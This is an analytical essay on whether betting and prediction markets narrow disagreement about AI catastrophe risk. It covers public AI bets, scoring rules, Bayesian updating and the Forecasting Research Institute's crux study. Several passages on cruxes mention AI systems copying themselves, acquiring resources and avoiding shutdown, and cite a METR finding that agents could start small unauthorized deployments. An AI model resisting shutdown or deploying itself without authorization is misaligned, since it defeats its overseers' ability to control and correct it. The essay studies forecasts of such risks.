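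Seeing other people's forecasts doesn't always help either. In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, an undergraduate thesis that Tetlock co-supervised, Chen (2023) studied 518 members of the public who forecast trends in climate, the economy and war. Each participant saw forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates, which Chen had adapted from experts' answers. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw teammates' views that were similar to one another, and the rest saw diverse views.

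Participants revised their forecasts more often after seeing similar views than after seeing diverse ones, but neither group ended up more accurate. Those who saw similar views also felt warmer toward conservatives. They rated liberals and moderates more warmly too, but those differences could easily be chance. Everyone saw some teammates' forecasts, so the experiment can't show whether seeing forecasts is better than seeing none. The results do count against the idea that seeing a wider range of views makes people feel warmer toward their opponents. A market price might be more persuasive than a set of conflicting forecasts, because it is a single number that doesn't show the disagreement behind it.

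### Growing more confident after betting

Betting could also push people apart. In a 1968 study, the psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster interviewed people at a racetrack. DePalma (2007) describes the study in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets*, drawing on a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People who had just placed a bet were much more confident in their horse than people who were about to, even though nothing about the horse had changed.

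The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit with one's actions. A person who has bet on a horse but doubts it will win can't easily take back the bet, so they drop the doubt.

Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same pattern among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition, an annual fair in Toronto. They interviewed people just before or just after they committed to playing a game of chance. The outcome of such a game is random, so the players can't have become more confident by learning something useful. In both studies, though, some people interviewed before betting may have changed their minds and walked away. Those interviewed afterwards had all gone through with it, so they may have been more confident from the start.

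A 2004 experiment avoided this problem by following the same people throughout. According to a summary by Mad Barn, a horse nutrition company, participants read about the horses in a simulated race and rated each one's chances three times before betting and once afterwards. Their ratings of the horse they eventually chose rose before they bet as well as after. Some of the added confidence therefore seems to come from deciding which horse to back, which a person could do without staking any money.

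A bet could widen a disagreement, at least until it settles, if it makes both sides more confident of winning. For example, a concerned forecaster might put the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 60%, a skeptical one might put it at 20%, and they might bet on it at 40%. If each then became five points more confident of winning, their estimates would move to 65% and 15%, and the gap between them would grow from 40 points to 50.

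It therefore matters how long the extra confidence lasts, but neither the racetrack study nor the fair study followed bettors long enough to show this. The climate market doesn't show it either, because most of its bets settled within days and the final survey came after all of them had settled. Bets on AI often run for a year or more. During that time, each side has a financial reason to hope it is right and probably pays more attention to news that favors its position.

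Forecasting tournaments seem less likely to harden people's views, because a forecaster who becomes less sure can enter a lower probability. Traders in a market with plenty of buyers can do much the same by selling. Two people with a private bet usually can't get out of it, so private bets are the most likely to harden views. They could both write down a new probability every month and show it to each other, which would at least make it easier to admit doubts.

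### What a test with AI would require

None of these studies involved bets on AI, so applying their results to AI risk means reasoning by analogy from climate, politics and horse racing. A direct test would adapt the 2022 climate study. Researchers would randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to bet on AI outcomes, to bet on sports, or to read the same daily AI questions without betting. Comparing the AI bettors with the readers would show whether betting has any effect beyond that of paying attention. All participants would estimate the probability of various AI harms before the study, just after it and six months later.

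The test would need a large sample because it would measure the difference between two small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.12 points between the effects on Democrats and on Republicans, with data as noisy as in the climate study, researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group to finish, more than four times as many as Cerf and colleagues had. About a third of the participants in that study dropped out or bet too little, so researchers would have to start with about 2,200 per group.

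Organizers would also need to choose the questions carefully. The badly set thresholds in the climate market show that organizers can favor one side by accident, and on AI each camp would suspect them of doing it on purpose. Having one person from each side write half of the questions would make that suspicion harder to justify.

There are too few AI forecasters for a study of this size. But forecasters give probabilities, which show much smaller changes in belief than a seven-point scale does, and they can explain why they changed their minds. Following a few dozen of them through a set of resolved questions could therefore be more informative than surveying thousands of partisans, especially if only some of the forecasters bet money on the answers.

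## How a bet on AI is built and what accepting it reveals

Two people who bet on AI have to agree on the event, the date, the source of resolution and the sums each side puts up, whose ratio gives the odds. Remmelt and Marcus agreed on all of these in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, for a bet that runs to the end of 2026. (This Marcus is not the AI skeptic Gary Marcus, who made a different bet.) They defined a crash as at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. If a crash happens, Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000. If not, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000.

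A bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Remmelt's is 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%, so he expects to gain if he thinks a crash is more likely than that, and Marcus expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely. Remmelt once put the chance at a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. In a later comment under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he lowered his estimate to about one in eight, which implies an expected loss of about $1,250, but he kept the bet. A private bet therefore shows roughly what someone believed when they accepted it, and they may have changed their mind since.

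### Payments that reward an honest probability

Even on that day, Remmelt's acceptance was compatible with any estimate from 17% to 100%. To learn the exact estimate, a researcher needs a payment that depends on the number the forecaster gives, and most such payments reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and will be paid $10 times the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. Saying 70% earns $5.80 on average, but saying 100% earns $7, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain.

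The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, removes that temptation. Let p be the probability a person believes, q the probability they state and S the largest possible payment. The rule pays S[1 − (1 − q)²] if the event happens and S(1 − q²) if it doesn't. The average payment the person can expect is then

S[1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²].

The person can choose only q, the probability they report, and they expect to earn the most when q equals p, the probability they believe. With S at $10, a forecaster who believes 70% expects $7.90 for reporting 70% and $7.50 for reporting 90%.

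The rule has weaknesses that matter for AI. Small exaggerations cost very little. A Democrat who overstates the chance of an AI accident by five points gives up only 2.5 cents of that $10. The rule also gives people little incentive to distinguish between small probabilities. A skeptical forecaster who believes 0.12% but says 1% loses about 8 cents on average, even when S is $1,000. Finally, the rule assumes that people care only about their average winnings, but those who dislike risk do better by shifting their answers toward 50%.

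A researcher can also estimate someone's probability by offering them many simple bets at different odds. Someone who would bet on an accident at a break-even probability of 20% but not at 30% has an estimate somewhere in between. Public bets on AI, however, are nearly always a single offer at one set of odds.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known bet on AI progress is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

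Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 90.9%. At 95% he gains $900 on average, and at 90% he loses $200. Marcus gains on average at any probability below 90.9%. Even if he thought Brundage had an 80% chance of winning, he would expect to gain $2,400. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show that Marcus thinks the tasks are out of reach. A note later added to the announcement advises readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

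Other forecasters thought at first that Brundage had offered far too much. In January 2025, when 54 people had made a forecast on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus, the forecast was a 17% chance that he would win. At that probability, his side of the bet loses more than $16,000 on average.

AI has improved a lot since then. At the end of 2025, Marcus counted at most four tasks solved by any system, and possibly none. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, which is to answer questions about a new novel. As of December 2026, the status varies by task.

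The game task requires a system to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored up to 99.9% on unfamiliar puzzle games and used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Those games are small and turn-based, and commercial games are more varied, but AI looks close to being able to do this task.

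Another task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, in Lean, a language for writing such proofs. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its library have "full confidence" in the proof, which has no readable version. The bet requires something slightly different, since the AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 existing papers, but a system that can write such a proof can very probably translate one.

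It is unclear whether the same proof would count toward the task of making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discoveries, because the bet requires "little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months and that current AI could not have done it alone. The judges would have to decide whether that much guidance rules the proof out, and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts.

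The software task is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay from early 2026, notes that AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, though "not perfectly", and newer models are better. Creative work is further behind. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, AI clearly couldn't yet turn a one-paragraph request into a text adventure as good as the best human ones by August 2026. This suggests that Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays remain difficult.

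Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he may well lose even if it completes most of the list. If it fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, Marcus wins even if it does the other seven. If those seven were certain and these three were independent, each of the three would need a 55% chance of success for Brundage's overall chance to reach 90.9%. They probably aren't independent, since a system that can write a great novel can probably write a great screenplay, and that raises the chance each would need.

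A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will have broad discretion and may take months to decide, so the result could come well into 2028. The judges will ask whether AI could have done each task by the end of 2027 at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This stops Brundage from losing merely because nobody tried a task with no commercial value, but the judges may have to estimate how an attempt nobody made would have gone.

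The money at risk is also less than it looks. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 either way and the result decides only who picks the charity. If he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's choice of charity would do half as much good as one given to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him the equivalent of $1,000. The break-even probability is still 90.9%, but he loses half as much if he is wrong, and reputation may matter more to both men than the money.

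Brundage and Marcus agree more about the dangers of AI than their bet suggests. Brundage thinks there should be "brakes" on AI progress, and Marcus worries about rapid progress without matching work on aligning AI with human values. They bet on how capable AI will be, so the judges' ruling need not change either man's view of the risk of catastrophe.

### Betting on the end of the world

In an ordinary bet, the loser pays at the end. A concerned forecaster who bets on extinction this way can only lose, because nobody could collect if it happened. Refusing such a bet is therefore sensible at any odds and doesn't show what the forecaster believes.

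The optimist can get around this by paying first. Caplan (2017) describes such a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030.

Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would lose even after most of the collapses that count as existential catastrophe. Caplan also wins if a person who wanted to end the world did it with an AI they controlled. If either man dies, the debt passes to his heirs.

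Without discounting, the break-even probability of the world ending is 50%, because Yudkowsky ends up $100 ahead if it ends and $100 behind if it doesn't. With discounting at an annual interest rate r after inflation, Yudkowsky should expect to gain only if he puts the probability above 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2, and Caplan only if he puts it below that.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet of the same form, between Caplan and Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. The debt doubles in less than four years instead of thirteen, so interest matters much less.

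| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even probability, Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Break-even probability, Colburn's bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | None needed | 27% |

At 5.5% interest, $100 grows to about $200 in 13 years, so Yudkowsky would break even on the bet even if there were no risk of doom. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as mainly one on interest rates staying below 5.5%. The break-even probability also depends on whether Caplan expects to be repaid. At a 2% rate, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of doom below 35%, or below 28% if he also thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay.

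The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will repay a mortgage after the world ends either. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% after inflation. If the world survived, he would owe the bank about $147 in 2030, compared with $200 under the bet. If it didn't, he would owe nothing either way. Someone who can borrow on ordinary terms should therefore turn Caplan down, however likely they think the world is to end. Anyone who accepts must be short of credit or want something other than the money.

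Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and that he hoped to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a firm view. The joke makes the 50% figure almost useless as a measure of his beliefs.

Caplan argues that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to be doing so. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects extinction by 2030, but it has little force against the concerned camp's estimate of 20% by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, which is like lowering the interest rate on a loan by about 0.3 percentage points, and few people would borrow for so small a difference.

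The same arithmetic makes a prepaid bet on 2100 nearly hopeless. At 2% interest, a skeptical forecaster who pays $100 now would want at least $434 back in 2100, and a concerned one would agree to repay up to $541. They could settle on an amount in between, but if interest rates averaged 2.3%, repaying an ordinary $100 loan would also cost about $541. The two would mostly be betting on interest rates and on whether their heirs would settle the bet.

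Another bet tests the disagreement about danger more directly. A reader commenting on Caplan's post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1%. It is also the outcome that would count most against his view. Unlike in the bet with Caplan, he owes nothing if superintelligence takes longer than he expected.

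### Wording, other motives and who accepts

People argue about a bet's wording even when they trust each other. After announcing their bet, Marcus and Brundage added that the AI's biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times in length and quality, and they narrowed the mathematics task when a mathematician objected to it. The outcome of a bet can also depend on how a test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of games when it could carry forward only its own notes between moves, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning, so two people on opposite sides of a bet that an AI would pass 80% could both claim to have won.

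Some bettors name a judge to decide who won. In the bet described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has transformed the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself judges whether it plausibly has. This works only because Karnofsky trusts him. The loser can also concede, as the mathematician Daniel Litt did in a bet about AI-written papers, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

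A person's other investments can also distort what a bet reveals about their beliefs. Suppose someone has savings of $20,000, much of it in AI shares, and expects to be left with $14,000 if a serious AI accident happens next year. On a common assumption about how people value money, each dollar would matter about 43% more to them after an accident. If they think an accident is 10% likely, it makes sense for them to pay almost 14 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, because the contract works as insurance. An observer would think they were more worried than they are. Skeptics are probably more likely to own AI shares than people who fear the industry, so hedging could make the two groups' beliefs look closer than they are.

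When the stakes are small, other motives can outweigh the money. One commenter complained that Caplan and Yudkowsky were using trivial sums to signal sincerity about the most important issues of the day. A hundred dollars over 13 years is less than $8 a year, and the publicity was surely worth more to both men. Small payments did change many partisans' answers in the survey experiments, but those respondents were anonymous, while public figures can gain attention from a bet they expect to lose.

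The people who accept bets are also unusual. By Caplan's account, nobody else tried to make the end-of-the-world bet with him for nine years, although Yudkowsky has a large following. Those who didn't bet may have doubted their own forecasts, known that a bank would lend on better terms, or never heard of the offer. Another commenter suspected that Caplan is better at finding people willing to make bad bets than at being right. Anyone he offers a bet has reason to consider this, and a cautious person may decline even if they disagree with him.

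Typical Democrats and Republicans are even less likely to take part. The public bets described here are between people who write about AI or economics, have a definite forecast and enjoy defending it. A partisan who tells a pollster that AI poses a high risk of extinction may do none of these things. If researchers simply invited the public to bet, any narrowing of disagreement among those who accepted might not carry over to the rest. Giving every participant money to bet with, as Cerf and colleagues did in the climate markets, reduces the problem, though a third of their participants still dropped out or bet too little.

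### What AI contracts ask

A prediction market avoids some of these difficulties because traders can stay anonymous and can sell when they change their minds. But traders can only bet on questions that someone has written, and a question about AI needn't be about risk. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, on a site where people trade with play money, stood at 3% in spring 2026. A trader who foresaw that AI would prove the hypothesis in 2026, which hardly anyone did, would still have lost by buying "yes", because the proof came from Anthropic's model and not OpenAI's. The price could have changed a lot without showing whether AI had become more dangerous.

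Prices on contracts about AI danger are weak evidence of what traders believe. An older list on the page for Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows 7% for AI wiping out humanity before 2030 and 12% for a nearly identical question. Buyers of the first can never collect if they are right, so they can profit only by selling at a higher price. Traders who bet against extinction will get paid in 2030 if humanity survives, but at 7% they gain only about 7.5% for tying up their play money until then, so few have much reason to push the price down to what they believe. The second question cancels all trades in 2027, so anyone who holds until then neither wins nor loses.

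Questions about government action or accidents are more promising because they can resolve while people are still around to be paid, but they need careful wording. A later clarification to one of Manifold's 2026 questions, about an international agreement on AI, requires the agreement to be legally binding and signed by at least three countries. A trader who had bought because of a joint declaration would have found that it didn't count. Skeptical and concerned traders could both be right about what governments would do and disagree only about what the question meant.

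## How much a near-term outcome should move a forecast of catastrophe

The result of a bet on AI should change two people's views on catastrophe only as far as it is evidence about catastrophe, however carefully they word the bet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

### When both sides read the evidence alike

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% probability is the same as odds of 0.25, because the event is a quarter as likely to happen as not. To update on new evidence, a person multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if catastrophe isn't.

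Suppose a serious AI accident happens next year. A concerned forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a skeptical one puts it at 0.12%, and both accept that such an accident is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The concerned forecaster's odds triple from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. The skeptical forecaster's odds triple from about 0.0012 to 0.0036, or 0.36%. Although they agree on how strong the evidence is, the gap between their forecasts grows from about 20 percentage points to more than 42.

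The table extends the example to several independent pieces of evidence. Each alarming piece is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and each reassuring piece is three times as likely if it isn't.

| Evidence | Concerned forecaster | Skeptical forecaster | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reassuring pieces | 0.9% | 0.004% | 0.9 |
| One reassuring piece | 7.7% | 0.04% | 7.7 |
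| None | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| One alarming piece | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 |
| Three alarming pieces | 87% | 3.1% | 84.0 |
| Five alarming pieces | 98% | 23% | 75.8 |
| Eight alarming pieces | 99.9% | 89% | 11.2 |

In every row, the concerned forecaster's odds are about 208 times the skeptical forecaster's, because each piece of evidence multiplies both odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points shrinks only as both forecasts approach 0% or both approach 100%. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap quickly by moving both toward 0%. Alarming evidence widens it at first, and the gap is smaller than it was at the start only after eight pieces. If AI is in fact dangerous, years of settled bets could widen the disagreement between the two camps before narrowing it.

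Evidence reliably narrows a disagreement only when it supports one side's prediction over the other's. Suppose the concerned forecaster is 95% sure that the accident will happen by 2030, and the skeptical one gives it a 1% chance. If it happens, the concerned forecaster's probability of catastrophe rises only from 20% to 21%, while the skeptical one's rises from 0.12% to 5%. If it doesn't happen, the concerned forecaster falls to 1% and the skeptical one hardly moves. The gap shrinks from about 20 points to 16 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

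A person's current forecast of catastrophe must equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For the concerned forecaster, 0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%. A consistent forecaster can therefore expect the result to raise or lower someone else's forecast on average, but not their own.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

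A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question in dispute, as the accident would in the last example. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptical and concerned forecasters together to find the best cruxes about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together what evidence would change their minds. It followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters failed to persuade each other.

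The institute recruited 11 people for each camp. Nine of the skeptical participants were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

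For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which each had to summarize the other's views and suggest cruxes. The median skeptical participant spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no bonus for accuracy, and participants didn't stake any money. The project therefore shows how far discussion can bring the camps together without a financial incentive to be accurate.

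The skeptical and concerned participants' forecasts moved only slightly closer together. The median skeptical forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned forecast fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

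### What an answer is worth to one person

To compare possible cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how far a person expects the answer to move their own forecast. A person can't expect to move up or down on average, but they can expect to move. Let u be the person's current probability of catastrophe and c the chance they give the event in question. Let u₁ be their probability of catastrophe if the event happens and u₀ their probability if it doesn't. Then

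value of information = c·D(u₁, u) + (1 − c)·D(u₀, u),

where D measures the distance between a new probability x and an old probability y:

D(x, y) = x·log(x/y) + (1 − x)·log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The measure uses logarithms, which make it sensitive to changes among small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a move from 0.1% to 0.2% to count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she would raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the distance is 0.0080 for the increase and 0.0027 for the decrease, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

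Alice would learn the most from an infallible oracle that told her whether catastrophe would happen, and the value of that information would be 0.217. The question about self-copying AI scored about 2% of that maximum, which was good for this project and similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions. When Rosenberg and colleagues instead picked the best question for each participant separately, the median score was 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% in the skeptical group.

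Skeptical participants had little reason to expect their forecasts to move much. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because the average of their possible later forecasts would then exceed 0.1%. Such a bettor may be sincere and reasoning correctly when they say that no likely outcome would change their mind.

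### The best shared crux

Value of discrimination is how far the answer to a question is expected to narrow the difference between two people's forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the disagreement between two people at probabilities a and b by adding D(a, b) to D(b, a). The sum simplifies to

(a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b),

so disagreement is large when the forecasts are far apart both in points and as a ratio. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement expected once the answer is known. A positive number means that the two should end up closer, and a negative one means that they should end up further apart.

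The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the answers of Blake, a skeptical participant, and Yael, a concerned one (both aliases). Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptical and one concerned participant, theirs was the median for how much the crux would narrow their disagreement.

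| | Now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Difference (points) | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Blake thought 15%. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%. With that figure, the disagreement on the logarithmic measure shrinks from 0.493 to an expected 0.466, or just over 5%. They apply that percentage to the 22.7-point difference to get 21.48 points, while averaging the differences in the table directly gives 21.7. Either way, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would close the gap by about one point on average.

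Even that depends on whose probabilities one uses. By Blake's estimate of 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. By Yael's estimate, it is still 22.7, so she has no reason to expect any narrowing. The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. A positive finding would widen it, as in the accident example, because Yael would move by nearly eight points and Blake by a fiftieth of a point.

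The question hasn't been settled. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized deployment but couldn't keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down, which is less than the crux requires.

### Questions that make good bets and poor cruxes

The questions people most want to bet on are often not the ones that would change their minds. The table shows six of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues asked, all with a 2030 deadline. Each figure is a group's median, so no row describes a single person's views.

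| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned) | Chance of the event (skeptical) | Concerned forecast of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Skeptical forecast of catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
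| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

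The median participant in each camp gave the same forecast of catastrophe whether or not the government required testing before release, so losing a bet on that question would give neither a reason to change their forecast. They would still have reason to bet, since with $10 on each side at even odds, the median concerned participant would expect to win $6 and the median skeptical one $8. Five other questions also had no value of information for the median participant in either camp, including whether the U.S. economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether supporters of one American party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority.

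The event in the mathematics question has probably happened. The question's list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026. A panel must still decide whether the AI supplied the key pieces. Hardly anyone in 2023 would have called such a proof minor, but the median skeptical participant expected it to make almost no difference to the risk, and the median concerned participant expected it to leave them slightly less worried.

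Each camp would learn most from whether its own side changed its mind. The skeptical participants' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried. The concerned participants' most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would become much less worried. Most skeptical participants said these researchers' views wouldn't affect their own. For the median pair, the answer to the alignment question was expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and seeing that they haven't would make concerned participants slightly more worried.

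Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared. Participants probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers. A question about whether peers will change their minds is therefore a weak basis for a bet, since the loser would want to know what the evidence was.

### Why the camps disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest is that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. After the project gave them that time, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. They call this moderate evidence against the explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because the concerned participants put in less than half as many hours as the skeptical ones,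 and three of the 11 said they were dissatisfied with the other group.

Adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. These shares are rough because the sample is small. Many of the scholars could run a study together and look at the result, whereas the forecasters had only arguments and the news.

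The camps also expect different things to happen by 2030, as the table shows, but this explains little of their disagreement about 2100. No single near-term question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of it. Even if the camps agreed on the answers to all these questions, they would still be far apart about 2100, unless several answers together mattered much more than each did alone.

Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial support for the third explanation, that the camps have different expectations for the longer term. Both camps think AI will probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptical participants and 88% among concerned ones. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptical participant expected this in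 2450. Skeptical participants expected many tasks to still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to use the most powerful systems widely.

The camps come much closer to agreement when the question covers a thousand years and includes harms besides extinction, such as the loss of at least half the human population or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

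| When one of these harms happens | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

*Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.*

The two camps put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40% and 30%. When the set of harms is widened but the deadline stays at 2100, the concerned forecast is about 5 times the skeptical one, compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 20 to 27, and it shrinks only when the period is extended. Many skeptical participants did not think of themselves as unworried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

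This agreement is real, but it is of little use for betting because nobody alive will see the end of the period it concerns. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the harm comes this century or much later. If the camps differ mainly on timing, a quiet 2030 would match what the skeptical camp expects and be compatible with much of what the concerned camp expects.

### Different ways of reasoning

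The fourth explanation is that the camps have different worldviews, which affect much more than their opinions about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues support this with observations but did not test it. Skeptical participants tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

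One participant pointed out that the camps disagreed about which outcome needed explaining. Skeptical participants reasoned that several things must all go wrong before humanity dies out. If five things must go wrong and each has a 25% chance of doing so, the chance of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned participants reasoned that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If only two things must go right and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of survival is 81% and the chance of extinction is 19%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the results happen to be close to the two camps' forecasts. A near-term event can change one of the probabilities in such a calculation, but it can't easily show which calculation is the right one to use.

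A theorem by Robert Aumann gives a mathematical reason to think that differences in starting point matter. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes it this way: perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same probabilities, all know each other's current probabilities, and know that everyone is rational. The forecasters knew each other's numbers and still disagreed, so at least one of the other conditions must have failed. The paper singles out identical starting points as a doubtful assumption. The two camps also lacked trust in each other, since neither relied much on the other's reasoning.

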